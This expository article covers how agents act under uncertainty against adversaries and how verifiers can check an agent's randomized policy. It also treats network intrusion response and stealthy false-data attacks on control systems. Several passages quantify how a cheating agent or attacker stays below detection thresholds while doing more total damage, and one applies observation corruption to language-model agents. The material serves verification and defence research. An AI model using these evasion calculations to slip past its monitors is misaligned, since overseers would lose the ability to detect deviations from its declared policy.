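# How agents decide under uncertainty against adversaries, and why their integrity is hard to verify

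## Beliefs, random choices and what it means to check them

In game theory and computer science, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a person, firm, robot or computer program. Few agents see the whole situation they act in, so most have to act on probabilities. A doctor sees symptoms rather than the disease, and a poker player can't see the other players' cards. If an agent also faces an opponent who gains from predicting it, as the poker player does, it often does best to choose partly at random.

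Other people may depend on an agent of this kind and want to know whether it behaves as its owner promised. An agent has integrity if it acts on authentic inputs, follows its declared policy and makes its random choices honestly. A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has seen to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The verifier, who might be a regulator, a customer or another player in the same game, checks the agent's integrity with limited evidence. Random choices make this hard because an honest agent may act differently in the same situation. Fairly old probability theory and game theory are enough to work out how hard it is.

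### Acting on a belief

Partial observation means that an agent receives signals which depend on the true state of the world but does not see that state. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, took it from operations research and set it out for researchers in artificial intelligence. It has six parts:

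- S, the possible states of the world
- A, the actions open to the agent
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the reward the agent expects from taking action a in state s
- Ω, the observations the agent can receive
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent tries to maximise its total reward over time, usually discounting later rewards.

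Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability b(s) to each possible state given everything the agent has seen and done. After it takes action a and observes o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over all the states the agent might have been in gives the probability of landing in s′ before the observation is taken into account. The factor O(s′, a, o) then gives more weight to states in which the observation is likely. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

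Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. The other three look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. The agent starts with a belief of one third on each square that is not the goal. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its belief becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It moves east again, still sees no goal, and its belief becomes 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so it has learned from two identical observations that it is probably on the fourth square.

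The belief contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to the present state, so a policy can take the belief as its only input. For example, a policy might be to disconnect the machine once the probability of a break-in passes 30%. The policy needs the full set of probabilities rather than just the most likely state, because an agent that is very unsure where it is may need to ask for directions before doing anything else.

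Randomness can help an agent even when it has no opponent. An agent without memory has to treat all places that look alike in the same way, and Kaelbling and colleagues note that fixed rules of this sort tend to get stuck in loops. An agent that chooses at random will sometimes take the right action, so randomness serves as a substitute for memory. Once the agent tracks its belief, the problem becomes an ordinary decision process whose states are beliefs, and a policy without randomness can be optimal.

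Finding that policy is hard. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* that when the time horizon is unlimited and there is no discounting, no algorithm can always determine even whether an agent can reach a given set of states with probability above some threshold. Approximation can also take a lot of time and memory. They ran PRISM, a program that computes lower and upper bounds on the best achievable value, on a small grid problem. When they divided the space of beliefs at a resolution above 11, the program exceeded either one hour or 32 gigabytes of memory. A verifier therefore cannot in general check whether an agent follows the best policy, so the practical question is whether it follows the policy it declared.

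### Chance and opponents

Adding a second decision-maker turns the model into a stochastic game. Shapley introduced these games in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille describe them in *Stochastic games* (2015) as the first general dynamic model of a game. In the usual version, all players choose simultaneously, and their joint action determines both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players see only part of the state, the game is a partially observable stochastic game, and each player has to form beliefs about a world that includes other players who are also forming beliefs.

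An agent should treat chance and an opponent differently, although the two can look the same to it because it controls neither. Chance events have fixed probabilities. A sensor that fails 2% of the time will do so whatever policy the agent adopts, so the agent can estimate the rate and plan around it. An opponent can respond to the policy, so past frequencies may stop holding as soon as the agent acts on them. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes software that keeps the two apart. It assigns probabilities to chance events but not to an adversary's choices, and instead considers every way the adversary might choose.

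That caution can go too far by giving opponents information they wouldn't have. Hensel and colleagues mention the game Mastermind, in which one player guesses the other's secret code. If the guesser's choices are allowed to depend on the code, there is a trivial winning strategy, so no secret would count as safe. Opponents also have only partial observation, and a sensible model has to specify what they can see.

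Matching pennies is the simplest game in which choosing at random helps. Two players each show heads or tails at the same time. The agent wins 1 from its opponent if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the agent shows heads with probability p, its average winnings are p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against an opponent who shows heads and 1 − 2p against one who shows tails. An opponent who has worked out p picks whichever is worse for the agent, so the agent averages −|2p − 1|. If the agent always shows the same side (p = 0 or 1), it loses 1 every round. Its best choice is p = ½, which reduces its average loss to zero.

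If the opponent is instead a machine that shows heads 60% of the time whatever the agent does, the agent should show heads every time, which wins 0.2 a round on average. Tossing a coin against the machine would win nothing on average. Randomizing is worthwhile when the other side can respond to the agent's strategy.

A mixed strategy is a policy that chooses at random with fixed probabilities, so that an opponent cannot predict the choice. The probabilities need not be equal. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a game with two players and two actions each, in which the first player takes the first action 5/7 of the time in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The 5/7 comes from the second player's payoffs. One of the second player's actions yields 0.5 if the first player takes the first action and 0.2 otherwise,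 while the other yields 0.3 or 0.7. When the first player mixes 5/7 to 2/7, both of the second player's actions yield about 0.414 on average, so the second player cannot gain by favoring either one.

The agent that is mixing is also indifferent. In an equilibrium of this kind, every action it sometimes takes earns it the same on average. Heads and tails are therefore both correct choices in matching pennies, and a verifier who looks at one round can't fault either. If the agent drifts from playing one side half the time to playing it 55% of the time, its average payoff doesn't fall until the opponent notices. The agent has promised to choose with certain probabilities, and a verifier needs many rounds to get evidence about them.

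### Where integrity can fail

Three links connect the world to an honest action, and a break in any of them is enough.

An agent can calculate correctly and still reach a wrong belief if an adversary supplies its observations, because the belief formula assumes that every observation came from O, the known behaviour of the sensors. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, uses the same formula for software agents built on language models, whose observations are web pages, error messages and the output of other programs. To change the agent's action, an attacker has to move its belief past a point where the best action changes, which may take only a small shift. Mostafavi's claim that a large gap between the true and corrupted beliefs leads to a different action is therefore too strong as a general rule. A doctor who confuses two diseases with the same treatment, for example, still prescribes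 the right drug.

The agent may also compute something other than the declared rule, because of a bug or because its operator has substituted a rule that takes less computation or favours a friend. A verifier who has the inputs and the rule can redo the calculation. But if the rule is a mixed strategy, the calculation gives only probabilities, such as "A with probability 0.5", while the record shows only that the agent chose A.

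The random draw also has to be checked. An agent that alternates between A and B chooses each half the time, but an opponent will soon predict every choice. A verifier can catch this by looking at successive pairs, because a fair coin repeats its last result about half the time and this agent never does. A leak is harder to find. Suppose that the agent in matching pennies tosses a fair coin every round and tells its opponent the result in advance. The agent's choices are still random, so no test on them alone will reveal the leak, but the opponent can win every round. A verifier who sees both players' choices would need only a few rounds to notice, since an honest agent loses ten times in a row with probability 1 in 1,024.

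### Checking as a statistical test

To check a mixed strategy, a verifier judges whether the record was produced by an honest agent or by a dishonest or compromised one. The false alarm rate, α, is the probability that the check flags an honest agent, and the miss rate, β, is the probability that it passes a dishonest one. A stricter check lowers β but raises α.

The best test uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record under the dishonest explanation divided by its probability under the honest one. The verifier flags the agent when the ratio exceeds a threshold. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no other test with the same false alarm rate has a lower miss rate.

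How well even the best test can do depends on how different the two explanations are. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an honest distribution P and a dishonest distribution Q, KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and the smaller it is, the more observations the verifier needs to tell them apart. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, set out how it limits the error rates:

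α log(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log((1 − α) / β) ≤ KL(P‖Q)

The left side is also a KL divergence, comparing how often the check flags an honest agent with how often it flags a dishonest one. The check only processes the record, so it cannot create a difference that the record did not contain. When observations are independent, their divergences add, so n observations multiply the right side by n. Franzmeyer and colleagues design stealthy attacks around this limit by choosing how much divergence to allow and maximizing the harm an attack can do within it.

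If the divergence is zero, the record provides no evidence of whether an agent is honest. Any rule the verifier applies flags honest and dishonest agents with the same frequency, f. The false alarm rate is therefore f and the miss rate is 1 − f, so the two sum to 1 at any threshold. Franzmeyer and colleagues give the balanced case, in which each rate is one half, but the sum is the same for a verifier who never flags anyone and so raises no false alarms but misses every dishonest agent.

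Small divergences are more common, and detecting them takes many rounds. Suppose an agent should choose A half the time but chooses it 55% of the time, and the verifier wants a 5% chance of accusing an honest agent and a 5% chance of clearing a cheating one. In n rounds, an honest agent chooses A n/2 times on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. The surplus from cheating grows in proportion to n while the noise grows only with √n, so the surplus eventually stands out, but reaching the verifier's error rates takes about 1,080 rounds. By then the honest agent averages 540 choices of A and the cheating agent 594, and a cutoff at 567 gives each error a probability of about 5%. If the cheating agent chooses A 52.5% of the time instead, the deviation is half as large and the number of rounds needed quadruples to about 4,320.

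An agent that cheats with a smaller bias can also do more total damage before it is detected. In matching pennies, an opponent who knows that the agent shows heads 55% of the time can play tails every time and win an average of 0.1 per round. The table shows how much the agent loses in total before a verifier who sees only its choices can keep both error rates to 5%.

| Actual probability of A (declared: 50%) | Rounds needed | Loss per round | Loss over those rounds |
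|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 265 | 0.20 | 53 |
| 55% | 1,080 | 0.10 | 108 |
| 52.5% | 4,320 | 0.05 | 216 |
| 51% | 27,050 | 0.02 | 541 |

Halving the deviation halves the loss per round but doubles the total loss before detection, because detection takes four times as many rounds. An agent that cheats by less each round can therefore take more in total, provided the game goes on long enough.

The bound from the KL divergence is lower. For 50% against 55%, the divergence is about 0.005 per round, and 5% errors in both directions require a total of about 2.65, so a check needs at least 527 rounds. A check of fixed length may need more, but a verifier who can stop early can come close to the bound with Abraham Wald's sequential test of 1945. The test updates the likelihood ratio after every round and stops as soon as the ratio is clearly high or clearly low. In this example it needs about 530 rounds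 on average, though an unlucky run can last much longer.

All of these figures apply only if the verifier knows what kind of cheating to look for, which it seldom does. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* instead averages the likelihood ratio over a range of plausible deviations in each round and multiplies the averages together. If the agent is honest, the expected value of the product never rises above 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The verifier can therefore check after every round without raising the false alarm rate. But the deviations in the experiment are large. One player moves from 5/7 to 17/20 and the other from 5/11 to 13/20, for which the KL bound is only about 44 and 33 rounds. Detecting deviations of that size is weak evidence that the method would catch a cheat who stays within a percentage point or two of honest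 play.

A cheat may also vary its behaviour over time. *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) distinguishes strategies that hardly change from round to round, for which tests based on long-run averages are enough, from those that do change, which are a major complication and need different mathematics. Timing can also help the verifier. For example, an agent might play honestly in nine rounds out of ten and always choose A in the tenth, when the stakes are high. Overall it chooses A 55% of the time, so a verifier who counts only totals again needs about a thousand rounds. A verifier who knows which rounds have high stakes can check just those. An honest agent chooses A in five such rounds with probability 1 in 32, while this cheat always does, so the five high-stakes rounds in 50 rounds of play are enough.

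When several parties make random choices, the verifier must also decide whom to blame. *Identifying the Deviator* (2022) considers Alice and Bob, who should each toss a fair coin repeatedly and who see each other's earlier results. An outside observer sees only the announced outcomes. If honest play would reach some target and one player's deviation causes the outcome to miss it, the observer can identify the culprit with only a small risk of blaming the innocent party. For example, if Bob's results keep matching the toss Alice has just announced, the observer should suspect Bob, because Alice could not have predicted the results of a fair coin. This guarantee covers only a single deviator and applies only when the target is missed. The observer also sees every outcome, which real verifiers often do not. *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring* (2017) notes that finding a deviator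 is in general undecidable when the players have imperfect information about the state of the game.

A deterministic agent is far easier to check. If its declared rule requires A in a given situation, an honest agent never chooses B there, so a single B exposes a cheat with no risk of a false alarm. If the cheat chooses B 5% of the time, the verifier has a 95% chance of seeing a B within 59 rounds, compared with about 1,080 rounds for a deviation of the same size from a fair coin. Halving the deviation only doubles the wait, to 119 rounds. This check depends on the verifier knowing what the agent knew. The robot in a building of identical corridors acts on a belief that depends on where it has been. A verifier who sees the corridor but not the history sees the robot turn left on one visit and right on the next, and may be unable to tell whether it is following a fixed rule or choosing at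 random.

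## A network defender who sees only alerts

A company's security team usually can't see directly whether someone has broken into its network. The team sees alerts from an intrusion detection system, software that watches network traffic for suspicious patterns, but ordinary customers set off many alerts too. Reacting to every alert cuts off customers, while waiting too long lets an intruder take over more servers.

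*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) models this problem as a game between a defender and an attacker who adapts to the defender's strategy.

### The game

The game has three states: no intrusion, intrusion under way, and game over. It starts with no intrusion and proceeds in 30-second steps. In each step, both players choose at the same time whether to wait or to "stop", which means to stop waiting and act. The attacker can stop twice, first to begin the intrusion and then to end it.

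The defender has seven stops and must use them in a fixed order, starting with the least disruptive. The first revokes user certificates, and the second blocks suspicious addresses. The next four drop traffic that triggers alerts, one priority level at a time. The last closes the gateway to the outside world, which shuts out the attacker and all the customers and ends the game. The game also ends if the attacker leaves or the defences defeat the intrusion. The probability that the defences defeat it in a given step is 1/14 when the defender has seven stops left and 1/2 when it has one left.

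The table shows the defender's reward in each step, where l is the number of stops it has left.

| State | Defender waits | Defender stops |
|---|---|---|
| No intrusion | 0 | −2/l |
| Intrusion under way | −1 | +20/l |
| Intruder leaves in this step | 0 | 0 |

The reward for a well-timed stop is ten times the penalty for a false alarm. Both grow as the defender uses up its stops, because the later stops are more drastic. A defender that uses all seven stops with no intruder present loses about 5.2 in total, as much as it would by ignoring an intruder for five steps.

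The attacker's reward is the defender's with the sign reversed, so the game is zero-sum. This makes the analysis a worst case, because real attackers rarely have interests exactly opposed to the defender's. A thief, for instance, gains nothing when a company blocks its own customers by mistake.

The game has one-sided partial observation. The defender sees only a priority-weighted total of the alerts at each step, while the attacker sees the alerts, the true state and everything the defender has done. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for making the attacker so well informed: some attackers are insiders, a defender generally doesn't know what an attacker can see, and the game is much easier to solve this way.

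### From alerts to a belief

Until the game ends there are only two possible states, so the defender's belief is a single number, the probability that an intrusion is under way. Suppose this probability is 10% and the defender sees an alert pattern that is four times as likely during an intrusion as without one. The odds of an intrusion rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. If the same pattern arrives again, the odds rise to 16:9, a probability of 64%.

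This calculation leaves out the possibility that the attacker begins an intrusion between alerts, so the defender also has to assume a probability for that. If it assumes that an attacker who is still outside has a 20% chance of beginning in the next step, its belief rises from 10% to 28% before it sees any alert. The first alert pattern then raises its belief to 61% instead of 31%. If the defender acts at 50%, this assumption makes it act on an alert pattern that would otherwise have left it waiting. A defender that starts at 0% and assumes that nobody ever attacks will stay at 0% whatever alerts it sees.

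Hammar and Stadler's belief formula therefore contains the attacker's strategy as well as the behaviour of the sensors. That strategy may depend on the defender's belief, since the attacker sees the same alerts and can work out what the belief is. A sensible attacker would start when the defender is least suspicious. The attacker's and defender's strategies therefore have to be solved together, so the problem is modelled as a game rather than a POMDP.

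The factor of four also depends on an assumption about the attacker. Suppose the pattern appears in 10% of normal steps and in 40% of steps during the kind of attack the defender expects. Ten steps without the pattern then lower a 10% belief to about 0.2%. But if the actual intruder works quietly enough to trigger the pattern in only 10% of steps, those ten steps contain no information and the belief should have stayed at 10%. Hammar and Stadler's attacker can't do this. It draws its commands at random from a fixed list, so it can choose when to attack but not how noisily. (An attacker who forges the alerts themselves would break the formula in another way.)

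### When to act

Optimal stopping is the branch of mathematics that studies when to act as evidence comes in. Waiting brings more evidence, but here it also adds a penalty of 1 for each step an intruder is inside.

Looking only one step ahead gives a rough answer. With belief b and l stops left, the average reward is 20b/l − 2(1 − b)/l for stopping and −b for waiting, assuming the intruder does not leave in that step. Stopping is better when b exceeds 2/(22 + l), which is 6.9% with seven stops left and 8.7% with one left. The full calculation must also include future rewards, because a stop used now is not available later.

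Hammar and Stadler prove that the full solution still uses thresholds. Against any fixed attacker strategy, the defender has a best response that stops exactly when its belief that an intrusion is under way reaches a threshold. There is one threshold for each number of stops left, and the threshold never falls as the stops run out. The attacker has thresholds too, if the defender is never less likely to stop at a higher belief and always stops when certain of an intrusion. An attacker outside the network holds off when the defender is likely enough to stop, and an attacker inside leaves when that probability is high enough.

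The defender's result requires total positivity of order 2 (TP-2), which means that a higher number of alerts must be at least as strong a sign of an intrusion as a lower number. An attack that switched off the logging would violate this condition, because an unusually low number of alerts would then be suspicious. In Hammar and Stadler's measurements, almost all pairs of alert levels satisfied the condition, so the theorem applies to their network only approximately. Hammar and colleagues note that when the condition fails, threshold strategies can still come close to the best response, but they are no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

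By the theorem, a fixed threshold is good enough against a fixed attacker, but it is risky against one who adapts. If the defender always stops when its belief in an intrusion reaches 50%, an intruder who follows the same alerts can leave in that same step. Both then get zero for that step, and the defender never earns the reward for catching anyone. Choosing the threshold at random makes the defender less predictable. Hammar and Stadler show that the game always has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but they can guarantee one without randomness only in the special case where the defender's belief is zero exactly when there is no intrusion. In that equilibrium, the defender acts on the slightest suspicion and the attacker stays out.

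### Learning the strategies by self-play

Computing an exact equilibrium is intractable for partially observable stochastic games in general, so Hammar and Stadler approximate one by fictitious self-play. Each player starts with a random strategy. In each round, each player learns a best response to the other's current strategy and adds it to a collection of its earlier responses. Its strategy for the next round is to draw from that collection at random.

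The threshold theorem makes this much faster. A defender with seven stops needs only seven thresholds, and the attacker needs 14, seven for starting an intrusion and seven for leaving. Threshold Fictitious Self-Play (T-FP) adjusts all of a player's thresholds up or down by small random amounts, simulates the game with those changes and with the opposite changes, and moves the thresholds in the direction that did better. It converged much faster than neural fictitious self-play, a general method that does not use the thresholds.

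To allow this gradual adjustment, T-FP makes the probability of stopping rise smoothly around each threshold instead of jumping from 0 to 100%. With a threshold of 50%, the defender stops with probability 0.03% when its belief is 40%, 83% when it is 52% and 99.97% when it is 60%. Drawing at random from several thresholds spreads the randomness over a wider range of beliefs.

A verifier can still tell that some individual decisions by such a defender were wrong. If all the thresholds in the collection lie between 40% and 60%, a defender that acts at a belief of 10% has almost certainly not followed its policy. To judge decisions within that range, the verifier needs a record of many incidents, as with any mixed strategy, and most companies will have few. The verifier also needs to know in advance which attacker strategy the defender assumed. Otherwise, an operator who acted at 31% could claim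 afterwards to have expected the more aggressive attacker that would have put the belief at 61% in the example above.

### Tests on a copy of the network

Hammar and Stadler built a copy of a company network with 31 devices, simulated customers, real attack software and Snort, a widely used intrusion detection and prevention system. They recorded alerts over 23,000 steps, fitted one probability distribution to the alerts from steps without an intrusion and another to those from steps with one, and used both in a fast simulator to train the strategies. They ran 500 rounds of self-play, which took about five hours, and repeated the run four times. After each round, they tested the current strategies in 500 simulated games and five games on the copied network.

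They compared the learned defender with three simpler rules. One stops at any alert, another stops when Snort has dropped 100 packets, and the third is given the intrusion's start time, which no real defender could have. Intrusions lasted two steps on average against the learned defender and three against the Snort rule, a difference of about 30 seconds. They lasted close to zero steps against the any-alert rule, but only because that rule tended to use up all its stops before an intrusion began.

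The learned defender also blocked the most attacker traffic, but it blocked slightly more customer traffic than the Snort rule did. The any-alert rule's results are harder to interpret, because the paper reports that the rule blocked the least attacker traffic but also describes it as blocking nearly all traffic. As the attacker learned, the any-alert and Snort rules did worse while the learned defender improved. This is the paper's best evidence for training against an attacker who adapts, since a test against a fixed attacker would not have shown the two rules' decline.

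The defender's strategies performed similarly on the copy and in the simulator, but the simulator's alert distributions came from that same copy. For safety reasons, Hammar and Stadler did not try the strategies on the live network, so the tests don't show how the defender would cope with customers or attackers who behave differently from the simulated ones.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

In a zero-sum game, a defender that plays an equilibrium strategy gets at least the value of the game on average, whatever the attacker does within the rules of the model, even if the attacker plays badly or has a goal other than hurting the defender. The value is never above zero, because an attacker can always stay away. Hammar and Stadler estimate that it is lowest when the defender believes the chance of an intrusion is about 25%. At that point the defender is quite uncertain but not yet suspicious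 enough to use its stops.

The guarantee covers the average over many games, so a single intrusion can still do far more damage. It also does not make the defender's belief accurate, because a belief of 64% is a true probability only if the attacker follows the assumed strategy.

Self-play only approximates an equilibrium. Hammar and Stadler measure the remaining gap by adding up what each player could gain by switching to a best response, and they stop training when the total falls below 0.2, a fifth of the penalty for leaving an intruder alone for one step. But they also estimate the best responses by learning, so an attacker who found a better response than the learned one could gain more than the measured gap.

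A bigger limitation is that the guarantee applies only to attacks that the model includes. Hammar and Stadler's attacker chooses only when to enter and leave, and they name a wider choice of actions as future work. If an attacker can also choose quieter commands, the game changes, and the value computed for the original game does not bound the damage that attacker can do.

### When the model of the attacker is wrong

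Hammar and colleagues give the example of NotPetya, malware designed for destruction that spread around the world in 2017. Security researchers first mistook it for a version of Petya, a known ransomware program, and many organizations responded as they would to ransomware. The mistake delayed effective responses.

The paper's method, Conjectural Online Learning, gives the defender a set of possible models instead of a single one. After each observation, the defender updates the probability of every model by Bayes' rule. The defender then picks a model at random according to these probabilities and plans a few steps ahead as if that model were true, assuming that the defender will follow a simple fixed strategy after that.

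If the truth stays fixed, the defender's probabilities settle on the models that fit best, meaning those with the smallest KL divergence between their predictions and what the defender sees. If both players' behavior settles, they reach a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which each does the best it can given the models that best fit its own observations. Those models may still be wrong, and a player can remain wrong indefinitely if it is considering no better ones.

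*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) gives the example of a defender that blocks all incoming connections and is certain that this ends the intrusion, but the attacker has installed a backdoor that uses outgoing connections. If the block works in every model the defender considers, no amount of evidence can lead it to the correct model.

In one of Hammar's simulations, attacks always succeed, but the defender considers only success probabilities from 0 to 0.8 and settles on the one that fits best. In other simulations, the defender's options include the correct one. It finds that option after five steps when choosing between two possible attackers, and after 18 when choosing between two levels of customer traffic. If the traffic level changes at every step, it never settles on one. In all these settings, the defender performs worse as the error in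 its model grows.

Hammar also tested the method on a copy of a 64-server network against two settings of Snort, one that blocks high-priority alerts and one that blocks medium-priority alerts. The learning defender matched the better setting on both measures, blocking little customer traffic and much attacker traffic. However, the attacker attacked at every step, and the defender's two candidate models were exactly the two that the test used, one before step 50 and the other afterwards. The test therefore shows that the defender can detect a change between known conditions, but not that it can cope with an attack nobody has modelled.

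The threshold result is also weaker in this larger game, where the state is the number of compromised servers. Hammar and colleagues prove it only for a single server.

Later work keeps the belief and makes other parts more flexible. The defender in *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025) estimates its belief by particle filtering, which simulates many possible histories of the network and favours those that fit the alerts. It computes a basic policy in advance and improves it during operation by looking ahead. In *Online Incident Response Planning under Model Misspecification through Bayesian Learning*, Hammar and Li (2025) again use Bayesian learning to deal with wrong models, and they restrict beliefs to a limited set of values. The defender in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) models the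 attack itself in more detail. It infers the sequence of actions the attacker has taken and uses it to plan the recovery.

Relying on one inferred explanation is risky, and *Gather or Act?* (2026) helps measure the risk. In its tests on incidents in cyber-physical systems, giving the evidence moderately too much or too little weight did no measurable harm across all decisions. A responder trained to commit to a single cause did significantly worse than one trained on the cause that turned out to be right, at least when the scoring used the correct beliefs. But the possible causes include faults such as a broken link, which don't react to the defender. A strategic attacker could look for the most harmful errors, so even moderate errors may do more harm against such an attacker. Larger errors are a problem for *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which adds explicit beliefs to language models, because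 none of its guarantees hold if the model is simply wrong.

### What formal verification can prove

Model checking can cover every attacker in a model at once, while simulations and trials cover only those that somebody thought to include. A program examines every possible behaviour of the model and either proves that a stated property holds or finds that it fails. For a network defender, the property might be that it has a strategy that keeps the chance of a ten-minute intrusion below 5%, whatever the attacker does.

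No algorithm can answer all questions of this kind. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) note in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* that checking what agents can achieve is undecidable when they have imperfect information and perfect recall (they remember everything they have seen), even if nothing happens by chance. With chance events, the problem is undecidable even for a lone defender, because it includes the undecidable POMDP problem that Andriushchenko and colleagues describe. The difficulty is that a strategy with perfect recall can depend on a history of any length, so there are infinitely many possibilities to consider.

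Berthon and colleagues make the problem decidable by limiting strategies to finite memory. They model the memory as a machine with a fixed number of internal states, which is more powerful than a list of the last few observations. A machine with two states can permanently record whether a high-priority alert has occurred, while a defender that remembers only the last ten steps forgets the alert after ten steps.

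The belief in Hammar and Stadler's game can take any value between 0 and 1, so it does not fit in a finite memory. A defender could round it to the nearest percentage point, which gives 101 levels. Combined with the seven possible numbers of stops left, that makes 707 memory states. A proof about the rounded defender does not automatically apply to the original. Even if the program finds that no strategy with 707 states is good enough, a strategy with more memory might be.

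Berthon and colleagues also allow for errors in the model's probabilities. If an attack has a 30% chance of success in the model and the allowed error is five percentage points, the proof has to hold for every value from 25% to 35%. With such errors, the problem belongs to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains questions of the form "is there a strategy such that, for every response, the property holds?" These questions are decidable but can take very long to answer. The result also requires the defender's strategy to be deterministic, although its opponents may randomize. Hammar and Stadler's defender learned randomized strategies, which this kind of search would exclude.

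Checking one particular defender is easier than finding out whether a good one exists. Once the 707-state defender and its probabilities are fixed, an attacker who sees everything faces an ordinary Markov decision process, even if the defender randomizes. A program can then compute the highest probability any attacker could have of staying inside for ten minutes. Berthon and colleagues report that basic questions about reaching a given state can be answered in polynomial time, even with small errors in the probabilities. Hammar's backdoor would not count as a small error, because it makes an event certain when the model gives it probability zero.

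## Control systems and learning agents fed false sensor readings

The alerts in Hammar and Stadler's game were genuine, although an attacker caused some of them. In a factory or power plant, an attacker may be able to fake the observations directly. Controllers there read sensors and send commands to actuators, the heaters, valves and motors that act on the physical process. If an attacker takes over a sensor, the controller forms its belief from whatever the attacker reports.

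In 2010, the Stuxnet malware made centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran spin so fast that they tore themselves apart. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) describes how Stuxnet hid the damage with what engineers call a replay attack. The malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings before each attack and played them back in a loop during it, so neither the alarm software nor the control room staff detected anything wrong.

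### Readings from an imaginary tank

Suppose a controller keeps a tank of liquid close to a target temperature, and let x[t] be the number of degrees above the target at step t. A simple linear model of the tank is

x[t+1] = a x[t] + b u[t] + w[t+1]

Here a is the share of the deviation that persists to the next step, u[t] is the controller's command, b is the effect of a command on the temperature, and w is random noise with mean zero and variance σ_w². In this example, a = 0.9, b = 1 and σ_w² = 1. A controller with accurate readings can set u[t] = −0.9 x[t], which cancels everything except the newest noise and leaves the temperature with a standard deviation of 1 degree.

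An attacker who controls the sensor and knows the controller's rule can simulate a tank, using its own random noise and the controller's real commands, and report the simulated temperature instead of the real one. The controller then heats and cools the real tank to correct deviations that exist only in the simulation. The real temperature has a standard deviation of about 3.1 degrees, compared with 2.3 degrees with the controller off.

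Satchidanandan and Kumar point out that the controller can't detect this attack, because the imaginary noise has the same distribution as the real noise, so the KL divergence between false and honest readings is zero.

The attacker can do more damage by using the real measurements. If it reports every real disturbance with the sign reversed, the controller pushes the wrong way each time and the standard deviation rises to about 4.2 degrees. The reversed noise follows the same bell curve as the original, so the divergence is still zero. *An Optimal Linear Attack Strategy on Remote State Estimation* (2020) treats the attack as an optimization problem in which the attacker looks for the linear distortion that does the most damage at a given level of stealth.

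Stuxnet's loop was cruder than either of these attacks. Noisy readings never repeat exactly, so a program that looked for repetition would have found the loop within a minute. A longer recording avoids that problem, but Satchidanandan and Kumar cite a result by Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli that replay attacks succeed only against systems that meet a certain stability condition. In other systems, the mismatch between the old readings and the controller's current estimate keeps growing until it reveals the attack.

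### How much damage a given level of stealth allows

Most attacks leave some trace, so engineers need a measure of how faint it is. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, define two levels of stealth that don't depend on which check the controller runs:

- An attack is strictly stealthy if no check has a detection rate above its false alarm rate. The controller might as well guess.
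- An attack is ε-stealthy if no check that keeps its miss rate below a fixed level can make its false alarm rate fall faster than e^(−εk) in the long run, where k is the number of readings.

For every 1,000 extra readings, the best check's false alarm rate falls by a factor of about 22,000 when ε = 0.01, but by a factor of only 2.7 when ε = 0.001.

An attack is strictly stealthy exactly when the KL divergence between the distributions of attacked and normal readings is zero. An ε-stealthy attack has a long-run divergence per reading of at most ε, and the converse holds if the attack's long-run averages converge.

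The controller in this model uses a Kalman filter, the standard way to estimate the state of a linear system with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The difference between a reading and the filter's prediction is called the innovation. In normal operation, the innovations are independent draws from a single bell curve. Bai and colleagues show that an attacker can reveal itself in two ways, by changing that curve or by making each innovation depend on earlier ones.

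They also calculate the most damage that an ε-stealthy attacker can do. With one sensor, the attack can multiply the average squared innovation by at most δ, the larger solution of

δ = 1 + 2ε + ln δ

For small ε, δ − 1 is close to 2√ε, so an attacker who cuts the divergence to a hundredth still does about a tenth of the damage. The table gives the added squared error, as a multiple of the normal innovation variance, and the smallest average number of readings a check needs to keep both error rates to 5%.

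| ε (divergence per reading) | Added squared error per reading | Readings needed | Total added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 265 | 57 |
| 0.001 | 0.065 | 2,650 | 170 |
| 0.0001 | 0.020 | 26,500 | 530 |

As in matching pennies, an attacker who does less harm per step can do more in total before anyone catches it.

If the actuators can steer every measured output, an attacker can reach the limit by adding suitably filtered random noise to the commands. The attacker needs to know the system's parameters and the controller's original commands. Also knowing the true state of the process does not let it do more damage.

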